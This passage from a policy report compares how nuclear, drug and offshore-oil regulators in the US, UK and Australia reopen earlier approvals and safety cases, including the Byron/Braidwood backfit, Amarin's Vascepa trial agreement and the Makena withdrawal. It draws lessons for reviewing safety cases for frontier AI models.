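The NRC can also be bound by failing to respond. Under older guidance, included in an appendix to the panel's draft, an inspector who does not object to a practice has not normally approved it. But if a company submits a plan and goes ahead after the NRC fails to answer within a reasonable time, the NRC has tacitly accepted the plan, and a later objection may count as a backfit. An AI regulator with a small staff and a long queue of safety cases would have to be careful with such a rule.

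### What the guidance said afterwards

The NRC's 1990 *Backfitting Guidelines* said that costs are not considered when either exception applies. A 2020 draft revision changed this for the compliance exception. It cited *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency should normally consider cost before imposing a new regulation.

Under the draft, the staff first ask whether the public lacks adequate protection, then whether the compliance exception applies, and only then turn to a full backfit analysis. Before using the compliance exception, they must consider cost, and more carefully for older approvals. A rough staff estimate may be enough for an approval less than about two years old. For one more than about ten years old, the staff should identify the benefits of compliance and compare them with the cost. A plain factual error in an old approval may therefore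 go uncorrected if the correction is expensive and the risk is small.

The NRC draft also covers "forward fitting". If an owner asks the NRC to approve a change, the agency may make its approval conditional on a new requirement that the owner did not request. This gives the NRC another chance to raise its standards, but only when an owner requests a change. A frontier developer would probably return to its regulator much more often than a reactor owner, because it releases new models so frequently. Conditions on the next release could then achieve much of what reopening the last one would, unless the old model stayed in use.

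### Predictability against safety

The industry argues that an owner cannot plan around a standard that changes with the regulator's staff. A reactor runs for decades, and in that time the people who approved it retire and others with different views replace them. If each new group could demand changes without considering the cost, the owner would keep paying to reargue settled questions, and that money could not go to repairs that might matter more. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supported Exelon's appeal, and two senators later criticised the NRC for imposing the backfit.

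Critics have fought the rule since the NRC rewrote it in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged that version in court, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck it down because it could be read to let the NRC consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate. The NRC revised the rule in 1988 to exclude that reading, and the court upheld the new version in 1989. The NRC may now consider cost only when deciding whether to require improvements beyond adequate protection.

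The most detailed criticism of the Byron and Braidwood decision comes from Samuel Miranda, a retired NRC engineer who says he wrote both the 2005 notice and the 2015 backfit. In *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081*, Miranda (2020) pointed out that the owners of five other reactors had already solved the problem by upgrading a different set of valves to handle water, which he thinks was quicker and cheaper than Exelon's appeals. He also cited a September 2017 memo, written a year after the decision, in which NRC staff expressed "no confidence" in the premise the Executive Director had relied on. By his account, the staff then told other owners to expect close scrutiny of similar test results but did not apply the finding to Byron and Braidwood.

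If Miranda describes the memo correctly, it is the strongest evidence against the outcome. The panel deferred to the 2001 reviewers because they were informed experts who had considered the tests. A later finding that the tests did not support their conclusion would not necessarily make their judgment a mistake of fact, but the plants would then be operating on a safety argument the agency no longer believed. The rule allows this if the risk is small enough, and on the panel's figures it was very small. The NRC would be in a much worse position if its risk estimate had also relied on the doubtful tests, but the estimate of the maximum benefit assumed that every overfilled pressuriser led to a leak, so it did not depend on the valves closing.

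Miranda is less convincing about cost and time. He argues that a compliance backfit has no benefit to weigh, because it only restores safety that the plant should have had all along. But the fix would still benefit people living near the plant by making them safer than they were. He also calls it a gambler's fallacy to give weight to years of operation without an accident. For rare accidents he is nearly right. By the rule of thumb from the first section, ten years without an accident at four reactors rule out only rates above about 7.5% per year, so they can't show whether the risk is as low as one in several million. But the age of an approval still matters, because the owner of an older plant has usually spent more in reliance on the approval and the plant has fewer years left in which a fix could help.

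His complaint about who may appeal is harder to answer. Exelon had two appeals, and under the draft guidance only companies affected by a backfit can appeal. A neighbor of the plant who thinks the NRC was wrong to drop the backfit can only petition for enforcement. The NRC's Inspector General examined 38 such petitions filed between fiscal years 2013 and 2016 and found that none had led to an order. An appeal process open only to companies will tend to correct the mistakes that hurt them.

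### Certified designs in America and Britain

Companies can also ask the NRC to certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. For a plant built to such a design, section 52.63 largely replaces the backfit rule on the matters that certification settled. The NRC treats those matters as resolved when it licenses the plant, so opponents generally cannot argue them again at the licensing hearing. The NRC can change the certified design only through a public rulemaking and only on listed grounds. These include ensuring adequate protection, securing compliance with the rules in force at certification, correcting a material error in the certified information, and achieving a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost. The change applies to every plant that uses the design.

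This resembles the slow procedure the FDA had to follow for the Menaflex, but Judge Pillard's objection, that a mistake was harder to correct than to make, is weaker here. The NRC also certifies a design by rulemaking, so outsiders can comment both when it is approved and when it is changed. The extra finality also has a practical purpose, because a company that wants to sell ten identical reactors needs some assurance that the regulator will not order a different change at each site.

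Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also assesses designs early. If satisfied, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, which normally lasts ten years. The confirmation shows investors that ONR sees no fundamental obstacle, and ONR tries not to repeat work it has already done. But the law does not require developers to get a confirmation, and it is not a licence. Whoever builds the plant still needs a site licence and a safety case for that site, and ONR can add conditions to the licence at any time.

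British operators must also review the safety of each plant, usually every ten years, compare it with modern standards and make any reasonably practicable improvement, which in practice means any improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Under the American backfit rule, the regulator has to show that an improvement is worth making, whereas in Britain the operator has to show that it is not. Under the British rules, Exelon could not have ended the matter by proving that the regulator had accepted its valve tests in 2001.

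ONR did not treat an American certification as settling its own questions either. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006 and an amended version at the end of 2011. That same month, ONR gave the design only an interim acceptance, with 51 unresolved issues, and it did not issue the final confirmation until 2017.

### When another agency has already tested the reactor

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, pushes the NRC in the opposite direction. It tells the agency to create a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy has tested and shown to work safely. The NRC is to consider only the risks from the new uses it would license, and not revisit risks that the other department has already addressed. The order also calls for strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes once construction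 has begun. It gave the agency nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to make them final.

The argument for this is that a reactor that has run produces better evidence than a calculation, and that it would be wasteful to make a company prove the same thing to two parts of one government. A companion order signed the same day directed the Department of Energy to let private companies test reactors outside the national laboratories, so there should be more of this evidence.

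How much the NRC gives up depends on what counts as a risk that another department has "addressed". A test reactor may run for a few months on a remote government site with specialists nearby, while a commercial one may run for decades near a town. If the Department of Energy approved the valves for the test, the NRC could reasonably call wear over 40 years a new risk, but a company could answer that the department had already addressed the valves. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. The Department of Energy still promotes new reactors, so it is not an entirely disinterested reviewer.

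The order also limits what the NRC may examine, which the backfit rule does not. Under the backfit rule, the NRC could spend years re-examining the valves at Byron and Braidwood, and it needed the required justification only to impose a change. Under the order, the NRC should not examine certain questions even once, because another agency has answered them. If that answer was wrong, the NRC may have no reviewer who has looked at the data and no record of its own from which to show a mistake of fact.

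An executive order cannot override the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC itself to find that a reactor will adequately protect the public before it issues a licence. If the NRC relied on a Department of Energy test, it would still have to make that finding and defend it in court. It could do both more easily if the rules gave it access to the full test records and let it reopen any question they left unresolved. An AI regulator would need the same access if a law required it to accept the results of a defence agency that had tested a model for its own use.

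## Amarin's drug trial: a test method agreed in advance and then disowned

The FDA and the NRC had seen test results before they accepted the Menaflex and Exelon's valves. A regulator can also commit earlier, by agreeing with a company before a test begins on how the product will be tested. In 2009 the FDA made such an agreement with Amarin, a small drug company, about a trial of a purified fish oil. The trial succeeded on the agreed terms, but the FDA cancelled the agreement in October 2013 and later refused to approve the drug for the kind of patients the trial had studied.

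### How a special protocol assessment works

Before 1997, drug companies sometimes spent years and millions of dollars on trials, only for the FDA to change its advice about what it needed. Amarin's *Complaint*, from its 2015 lawsuit, calls this the "moving target syndrome". Congress responded with the special protocol assessment, in which a company sends the FDA its full trial plan before the trial starts. The reviewers have 45 days to assess the critical parts: which patients may enter, what dose they take, which outcome counts as success (the endpoint) and how statisticians will analyse the results. If the two sides agree, they put the agreement in writing.

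Under 21 U.S.C. 355(b)(5), the FDA can change the agreement after testing begins if the company consents in writing. Without that consent, it can do so only if the director of the division reviewing the drug decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has emerged since testing began, and that the agency cannot judge whether the drug is safe or effective without resolving it.

The FDA's guidance to companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), gives examples of such issues, including data that cast doubt on whether the endpoint matters to patients, safety concerns about the drug or similar drugs, and false statements or omissions in the company's submission. The director must warn the company in writing and offer a meeting before cancelling the agreement, and the company can appeal to more senior officials. A company that departs from the agreed plan loses the benefit of the agreement.

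Only ten of roughly 1,000 agreements were cancelled over seven years, according to *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (Rosebraugh, 2015), the FDA's sworn account of the Amarin dispute by the head of the office responsible for the drug.

### What Amarin and the FDA agreed

Amarin's drug, Vascepa, consists of EPA, an omega-3 fatty acid found in fish oil. It lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels, at least 500 milligrams per decilitre, mainly because such levels can cause pancreatitis. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group of people who had levels between 200 and 499 and already took statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Doctors treat this group to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

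The July 2009 agreement covered ANCHOR, a trial in this second group. Its main endpoint, the change in patients' triglycerides, was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Surrogates make trials much cheaper. ANCHOR needed about 700 patients and 12 weeks, whereas a trial that counts heart attacks needs thousands of patients and several years. But a surrogate is only useful if changing it also changes the outcome. Researchers had good evidence of this for LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, but not for triglycerides, as both sides knew.

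The FDA therefore required Amarin to start a second trial, REDUCE-IT, that would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Amarin had to enrol half of that trial's patients before the FDA would consider the ANCHOR application. Amarin says this cost over $100 million and delayed the application by more than 16 months.

ANCHOR met all its endpoints. At the higher of two doses, Vascepa lowered triglycerides by 21.5% compared with a mineral oil placebo. Amarin applied for approval on 21 February 2013.

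### Three trials of other drugs

Meanwhile, three large trials had tested whether adding a second drug to a statin prevents heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, tested fenofibrate in people with type 2 diabetes. AIM-HIGH tested niacin in 3,414 patients, and its organisers stopped it early because niacin was not helping. HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin, combined with a drug to reduce flushing, in 25,673 patients, and its results came out 16 days after Amarin applied. In all three, the added drug improved blood fats, including triglycerides, but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events.

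On 16 October 2013 the FDA asked an outside panel whether to approve wider use of Vascepa before REDUCE-IT finished. The panel voted 9–2 against. According to Healio's *FDA panel does not favor expanded indications for Vascepa* (2013), the members accepted that Vascepa lowered triglycerides but were not convinced that it reduced cardiovascular risk. The FDA cancelled the agreement 13 days later.

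Amarin objected that the FDA had learned nothing important since agreeing to the trial's design. The FDA had known in 2009 that triglycerides were an unvalidated surrogate when it accepted them, and it had agreed to an amended design in May 2010, two months after ACCORD-Lipid came out. Amarin also argued that the panel had judged ANCHOR on heart attacks, which the trial was never designed to measure.

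This is a fair complaint about ACCORD-Lipid, but it doesn't cover the two later trials. An assumption that three large trials have failed to support also deserves more doubt than one nobody has tested, so the FDA could reasonably have accepted triglycerides in 2009 and doubted them in 2013.

Amarin's better argument was about who had taken part in those trials. It said that about 74% of the patients in HPS2-THRIVE had normal triglycerides and that few if any were above 200. Lowering triglycerides might help people with high levels even if it did nothing for these patients. Fenofibrate and niacin also work differently from EPA, and a Japanese trial called JELIS had found 19% fewer major coronary events when patients took EPA with a statin. The patients and doctors in JELIS knew who was taking EPA, which weakens that evidence. But the three failed trials did not settle whether Vascepa would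 help the patients Amarin had in mind.

The statute, however, required the FDA only to identify a substantial scientific issue, not to prove that triglycerides were a bad surrogate. Reasonable doubt about the main endpoint surely qualifies. Amarin replied that the FDA had set itself a stricter standard by promising Congress not to change its view of an agreed trial unless unrecognised "public health concerns" became evident. Nobody claimed that Vascepa was dangerous, but encouraging millions of people to take a drug that may not help them is arguably a public health concern too.

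The review division refused to reconsider. FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin’s Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA* reports that the Office of New Drugs, which sits above the division, at first declined on procedural grounds to hear an appeal. Amarin then lost at two levels of formal appeal. The Irish Times' *Amarin slumps more than 20 per cent as drug appeal rejected* covers investors' reaction to the second loss. The FDA's final decision, in September 2014, relied partly on "reevaluation and improved understanding" of the science. The 2018 guidance uses almost the same phrase, so on the FDA's reading, a change in how experts interpret existing data can help justify a cancellation.

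In April 2015 the FDA refused the wider use and told Amarin that good results from REDUCE-IT could change its decision. On the same day it removed the corresponding uses from the labels of fenofibrate and niacin products. The FDA had applied its new view to everyone, but at different speeds. In May 2011 it had asked a panel what to do about Trilipix, a fenofibrate-type drug approved for use with statins. Four members voted to withdraw that use, six to keep it and add the ACCORD-Lipid results to the label, and three to leave the label alone. The FDA kept the use, added a warning and waited for the other trials. Trilipix, which was already approved, therefore kept the disputed use for four more years. Amarin had only an agreement about method, which the FDA withdrew within two weeks of the panel vote on Amarin's own drug.

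No court reviewed the cancellation in the lawsuit that followed. Amarin sued on free speech grounds because it wanted to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results, and it said expressly that it was not challenging the FDA's refusal. Engelmayer (2015), in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States FDA*, granted it preliminary relief on the free speech claim. The FDA's own officials therefore still decided what counts as a "substantial scientific issue".

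### What REDUCE-IT proved

Amarin announced the results of REDUCE-IT in 2018. The trial followed 8,179 patients on statins for a median of 4.9 years. Of those who took Vascepa, 17.2% had a heart attack, a stroke or another event on the trial's list, compared with 22.0% of those who took the placebo. The relative reduction was about 25%, and one patient avoided an event for every 21 treated. In November 2019, the same FDA committee that had rejected the wider use six years earlier voted 16–0 for approval (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Advisory Committee Votes Unanimously in Favor of Expanding Amarin’s Vascepa Label*). The next month, the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk.

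The dispute over these figures is about the placebo, which was again mineral oil. LDL cholesterol rose by about 10% in the placebo group and 3% in the Vascepa group, and a marker of inflammation also rose in the placebo group. If mineral oil was harming those patients, perhaps by interfering with their statins, it caused part of the gap between the groups. BioWorld reports that FDA representatives at the 2019 meeting called the data convincing and dismissed most of these concerns. A small rise in LDL seems unlikely to explain a 25% difference. But in 2020 a trial called STRENGTH tested a mixture of EPA and another omega-3 acid against corn oil in 13,078 patients and found no benefit. Either EPA works better alone or the mineral oil made Vascepa look better than it is, and settling which would take a trial of Vascepa against another placebo.

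The FDA may have been right to cancel the agreement even if Vascepa works as well as REDUCE-IT suggests. The FDA had stopped believing that a fall in triglycerides was good evidence of fewer heart attacks. In REDUCE-IT, patients benefited about equally whether or not their triglycerides had fallen below 150 after a year, which suggests that the drug works mostly in some other way. Amarin had argued in 2015 that EPA might protect the heart in several ways. In 2022 the PROMINENT trial tested another triglyceride-lowering drug, pemafibrate, in more than 10,000 people with diabetes and triglycerides between 200 and 499, the range that Amarin said the earlier trials had neglected. Pemafibrate lowered triglycerides by about a quarter but did not reduce cardiovascular events.

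So the FDA was probably right about the surrogate, although the drug turned out to be useful. Doctors could lawfully prescribe Vascepa to these patients throughout, and many did, but more patients would probably have taken it if the FDA had approved that use in 2013. However, early approval might have damaged REDUCE-IT, because people who can get a drug from a pharmacy have less reason to join a trial in which half the patients get a placebo.

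### Taking back a drug approval

If the FDA had honoured the agreement and approved the wider use, it would have needed legal grounds to withdraw that approval later. Section 355(e) of the same statute lists the main grounds, and the FDA must normally offer the company a hearing before acting on them.

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval without new evidence if clinical experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe. If the FDA can say only that the drug has not been shown to be safe, it needs new evidence, such as clinical experience that was not in the application or tests by new methods. It also needs new information to withdraw a drug because there is no longer substantial evidence that it works.

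In both cases that require new evidence, the FDA evaluates it together with the evidence it had at approval. A new study therefore allows the agency to reread the whole original file, including trials it once found convincing, and the old and new evidence together may justify a withdrawal that neither would justify alone. But the wording gives the FDA little support if it has only changed its mind about the original file, as it did with the Menaflex.

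The FDA may withdraw approval if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, without having to show that the drug is unsafe or ineffective. The text of the law does not require it to prove that the company lied. The FDA may also withdraw approval solely because a company refuses to let inspectors see or copy records that the law requires it to keep, which gives companies a reason to comply with inspections.

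The Secretary of Health can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard, and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that had caused fatal build-ups of acid in the blood.

### Makena: twelve years from approval to withdrawal

The usual procedure is much slower, as the FDA found with Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market based on a surrogate measure or an early clinical sign, provided that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. In the first trial, fewer women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, but the trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill. The confirmatory trial, nearly four times as large, found no significant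 reduction in births before 35 weeks and no improvement in the babies' health.

Congress had provided a faster withdrawal procedure for drugs with accelerated approval, separate from section 355(e). The FDA may use it if the confirmatory trial fails. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, records most of the steps that followed:

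| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| March 2019 | The company announces that the confirmatory trial has failed |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The company asks for a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The FDA holds the hearing |
| 19 January 2023 | The presiding officer submits her report |
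| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic versions |

The procedure took 30 months from the proposal to the withdrawal, and Makena stayed on sale throughout, even though the main facts were hardly in dispute. Covis, which had bought the drug's maker, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit, and the outside committee reached the same conclusion by a vote of 15–0. By law, the trial's failure to confirm the benefit was enough for the FDA to act.

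Covis argued instead that the FDA did not have to use its power. It said the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and it asked to keep Makena on sale for a high-risk group while it ran a third trial. Covis warned that without Makena, women would turn to versions that pharmacies mixed under looser quality controls. The committee voted 14 to 1 against the proposal. Several members thought a company should do its research with the drug off the market. The patient representative said that if Makena were on sale, she would "find a way to get it" rather than risk being given a placebo.

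One member, a statistician, said the two trials had put everyone back to "square zero", with no proof that Makena worked or that it didn't. That was still a reason to withdraw it, because the FDA does not have to prove that a drug is useless. A regulator that had to prove this would need a new trial each time, and the company would have little reason to pay for one.

According to Fortune (2023), Makena was the first drug approved on promising early data that the FDA formally forced off the market, because earlier companies had withdrawn their drugs themselves once the agency made its intentions clear. An agency that depends on companies to do this has less power than its statute suggests. Confirmatory trials are also often late, according to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals. Congress revised the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late to affect Makena.

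### Agreeing to a method and agreeing to a conclusion

Amarin and the FDA disagreed about what the FDA had promised. Amarin said the FDA had committed to treating a successful ANCHOR trial as the clinical evidence needed for approval, apart from narrow exceptions. The FDA says an agreement covers the design of a trial and does not guarantee approval, even if the company follows the plan exactly.

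An agency that commits to a method promises not to object later that the trial was too small or enrolled the wrong patients. The company still takes the risk that the results are bad or that other evidence outweighs them. If the agency instead commits to a conclusion, it promises to approve the product if the trial meets the agreed target, whatever it has learned in the meantime.

ANCHOR's agreed endpoint blurred this distinction. The trial showed that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, which the FDA never disputed. But the case for approval also depended on the claim that lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. ANCHOR did not test that claim; the two sides had built it into the method by making triglycerides the measure of success. When the FDA stopped believing the claim, it could keep to the agreed method only by approving the drug on evidence it no longer trusted.

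A capability test for an AI model rests on a similar claim. In the earlier example, the safety case assumes that a model that solves fewer than ten of the 50 hacking tasks can't carry out a serious attack. The regulator could agree in advance on the tasks, how to run them and how to score them. If the developer then did exactly that, it would be unfair to reject the result because 50 tasks were too few. But if another company's model solved six tasks and then carried out a serious attack, the regulator would have good reason to stop relying on the limit of ten, even though the first developer had done nothing wrong and had paid for the test in good faith. An agreement could therefore fix the tasks and the scoring but leave the regulator free to revise the limit if evidence from any model showed it to be unsafe.

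The FDA had also protected itself, and to some extent Amarin, by insisting on REDUCE-IT before it knew whether the surrogate was valid. Amarin resented the expense, but when the FDA stopped accepting triglycerides as a surrogate in 2013, REDUCE-IT, which measured heart attacks directly, was already under way. The company eventually used its results to win approval.

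## Offshore platforms and the Nimrod aircraft: what acceptance of a safety case is worth

The FDA and the NRC could go back on a decision only for particular reasons or through a particular procedure. Offshore oil regulators in Britain and Australia have much more freedom. They can order an operator to revise an accepted safety case, and operators must review their cases every five years even if nobody has found a fault. But the power to reopen a case is of little use if nobody reads the evidence. Britain's Ministry of Defence could have reopened the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft at any time, yet it had signed off its contractor's work with most of the hazards unresolved. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in the air and all 14 people on board died.

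### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 a night shift restarted a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Light liquid fuel leaked out and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The platform had a system of paper permits that should have warned the night shift about the valve, but the system had broken down, and neither the managers nor the government had noticed. The Department of Energy, which both promoted oil production and regulated its safety, had inspected the platform in June 1988, but Cullen thought its inspections were too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. He recommended requiring operators to show in a written safety case that they had found the ways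 a major accident could happen and had them under control. The regulator would then decide whether to accept the case.

In April 1991 the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no stake in oil production. Barrell (1992) lists safety cases and their acceptance among the new regulator's top priorities. Regulations followed in 1992, and after November 1995 it was an offence to operate an installation without an approved safety case, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*.

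### What British assessors check

The current rules are in the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before starting work, and cannot start until the regulator has accepted it. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and serious each one is, and chosen suitable measures to control it. It must also show that the operator's management system is good enough to keep the operator within the law.

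HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, written in 2006 for an earlier version of the regulations, says that assessors decide whether "a case for safety has been made". They expect the company to have searched systematically for hazards, explained how it dealt with uncertainty, and worked out which further safety measures were reasonably practicable. The safety case itself must contain the main arguments and enough detail to make them convincing, so a company can't leave an essential part in another file.

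HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the steps. An assessment manager first reads the whole submission and sends it back if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then assess the parts assigned to them and raise issues in writing. The company must answer each issue, and the specialists can reject an answer they find inadequate. A separate official decides whether to accept the case, by about day 180 for a production platform and day 90 for a drilling rig.

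All this goes well beyond facial review, but the specialists are still mostly testing an argument on paper. For the equipment itself, the regulations rely on an independent verifier to examine and test the parts of the installation that prevent or limit major accidents. The verifier must not check work it was responsible for. It sends its reports to the company, which is only required to keep them and act on them. HSE inspectors can get the reports by using their general powers to demand documents. An AI law that relied on independent verification organizations would have to specify whether their reports go to the developer, the regulator or both.

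The company remains responsible after the regulator accepts its safety case. It must follow the safety procedures in the case, and failing to do so is a crime. But it has a defence if following the procedure would have been bad for safety and there was no time to revise the case. If one of its activities significantly raises the risk of a major accident, it must reduce the risk, stopping the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours. The company is therefore expected to act if it sees that its accepted case is wrong.

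### How Britain reopens an accepted case

An accepted case lasts for the life of the installation, but the company must review it thoroughly within five years of acceptance and at least every five years after that. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says the purpose is to give the company, its workers and the regulator some confidence that the case is still "fundamentally sound". HSE suggests that the review team include people who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case, and it expects the team to consider new knowledge as well as physical changes. The company then sends the regulator a summary of the review.

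The company needs the regulator to accept any material change to the case, for instance one made because a production platform is moving. The regulator can also order revisions, but it must explain why each one is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If it then rejects what the company submits, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the installation must stop operating. HSE can also order a thorough review, and says it is most likely to do so when it suspects that the case no longer matches what happens on the installation.

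Regulation 26 of the UK Government's rules gives the regulator its broadest power. If the regulator considers the measures proposed in a safety case insufficient to meet the legal requirements, and notifies the company, the company must not operate the installation. The regulation does not require new evidence, a mistake of fact, a cost analysis or a period of notice. With this power, an agency that had lost confidence in the valve tests at Byron and Braidwood could have acted directly on its new opinion, although it would have had to defend that opinion if the owner went to court.

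The D.C. Circuit feared in the Petrocoal case that companies would not invest if they could lose an approval at any time. Yet offshore operators have built and run very expensive platforms for about three decades under British rules that give them little finality, which is fairly good evidence against the strong version of the reliance argument. The evidence is not conclusive for AI, because an oil company has to drill where the oil is, while an AI developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to launch in another.

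In practice, British assessors seldom need to reassess what HSE has already accepted. HSE tells them that "reassessment of previously accepted information is not required", and when a company submits a material change, HSE decides only on the parts of the case that cover it. This saves a lot of specialist time, and HSE keeps its power to look further. But the rest of the case may be reread only in the company's own five-yearly review, and HSE receives a summary of that review. If the first assessors missed an error in a part that never changes, it could go unnoticed for decades.

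Suppose the AI developer in the earlier example connects its accepted model to new hacking tools and submits a revised case. An assessor following HSE's instructions would study the tools but would have no particular reason to open the records of the original 50 test tasks, which show the twelve lost connections. But the new tools make those records more important, because the developer still argues that the underlying model lacks the skills for an attack.

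### Australia's five-yearly resubmission

Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), applies safety regulations that the Australian Government (2024) made to replace a 2009 version. NOPSEMA must accept a safety case that is appropriate to the facility and meets the requirements they list. Before rejecting one, it must give the operator a reasonable chance to change and resubmit it.

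NOPSEMA can also require an independent validator to confirm that a new facility's design and construction will protect the people on it. The operator must then satisfy NOPSEMA that the validator had the competence, ability and "access to data" to reach an independent opinion. This rule is useful for any system of private verification, because even an expert cannot assess a test if the developer withholds its records.

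NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new case or explain why it needs longer. A late decision is still valid, and these provisions do not treat the regulator's silence as acceptance, although NRC guidance sometimes does. The regulations state that neither acceptance of a safety case nor compliance with it reduces the operator's general safety duties under the governing Act.

The important difference from Britain comes after five years. An Australian operator must submit a revised safety case, which NOPSEMA accepts or rejects under the same requirements as a new one. According to the explanatory statement from the Australian Government (2024), the operator must do this even if it has already revised the case during the five years. (Britain's 1992 regulations also required regular resubmission, but a later version replaced this with the company's own review.)

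Regular resubmission lets the regulator reopen a case without accusing anyone of a mistake. It also brings old cases up to new standards. NOPSEMA told operators that any decision from 12 June 2025 would have to comply with the new regulations, even if the case was submitted earlier. Existing facilities should therefore come under the new rules as their five years run out, without NOPSEMA having to show that each change is worth its cost, as the NRC would have to. Operators know the date in advance and can plan for it, which answers part of the nuclear industry's complaint about unpredictability. The drawback is that NOPSEMA's staff must regularly assess cases even when they have no reason to suspect a problem.

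Some events require an earlier revision, including a proposed modification that the case does not adequately cover, the loss of a control measure that the case identified as critical to safety, and a significant increase in risk. The operator must also revise the case if the technical knowledge behind it has become so outdated that the case no longer meets the requirements. The operator therefore bears the burden of later discoveries. Failing to submit a required revision is an offence even if the operator did not intend to break the rule. Less significant changes can go through the operator's internal procedures without NOPSEMA's acceptance, according to NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management*.

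NOPSEMA can request a revision at any time. It must state its grounds, but the regulations do not limit them. The operator has 21 days to argue that the request is wrong, and must comply unless NOPSEMA withdraws it.

Withdrawing an acceptance is harder. NOPSEMA can do so if the operator has broken the safety provisions of the Act, disobeyed an inspector's notice or failed to submit a required revision, or if NOPSEMA has rejected a revised case. It must give 30 days' notice and consider anything the operator has done to fix the problem. It cannot withdraw an acceptance just because it decides that it should never have accepted the original case. It would first have to request a revision, give the operator a chance to improve that revision, and reject it. The old case would stay in force until then, although inspectors can issue separate notices to stop dangerous work.

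This arrangement avoids the problem in the Menaflex case because it expressly lets NOPSEMA act on a new opinion of old evidence. NOPSEMA also has a separate route for emergencies.

### Tipakalippa: could the regulator have been satisfied?

Outsiders can sometimes undo an acceptance that the regulator wants to defend. In *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court ruled on NOPSEMA's acceptance of an environment plan, a document separate from the safety case that companies need before they drill offshore.

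Santos, an Australian energy company, planned to drill gas wells in the Barossa field, north of the Tiwi Islands. The rules required it to consult people whose functions, interests or activities the drilling might affect. The regulator, NOPSEMA, could accept Santos's plan only if it was reasonably satisfied that the plan met a list of criteria, including that the consultation had taken place. It accepted the plan in March 2022. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan on the islands, went to court because Santos had not consulted him or his clan. A judge set the acceptance aside that September, Santos stopped drilling, and the Full Court dismissed the company's appeal in December.

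The judges asked whether NOPSEMA could lawfully have been satisfied by the plan in front of it. They did not decide whether the drilling would damage the sea, or replace NOPSEMA's view of the plan with their own. Santos argued for a narrow reading of "interests", but the court held that the word covered the clan's cultural and spiritual connection to the sea, so the people who held those interests were entitled to consultation. The plan did not show that Santos had consulted them. NOPSEMA therefore had no proper legal basis for being satisfied, and its acceptance of the plan was invalid.

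Unlike the NRC's appeals, this kind of review protects outsiders who were left out of the process. It also gives a regulator a reason to look for what is missing from the document, because a gap can get the decision overturned later. An acceptance that was unlawful from the start can be overturned however much the company has spent.

But a court that looks at the material the regulator had will rarely discover that the underlying data were wrong. In the AI example, if the law required an evaluation script and the developer had not supplied one, the court might ask how a score of four out of 50 could have satisfied the regulator. It could not have learned about the lost connections unless someone put the records in evidence.

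A similar challenge to an Australian safety case seems possible. The operator must show, to NOPSEMA's "reasonable satisfaction" and with adequate documents, that it effectively consulted the facility's workforce while preparing the case. If the documents showed no such consultation, workers could argue that NOPSEMA had no basis for accepting the case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and was destroyed. The 14 deaths were the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave had led the official review of the accident.

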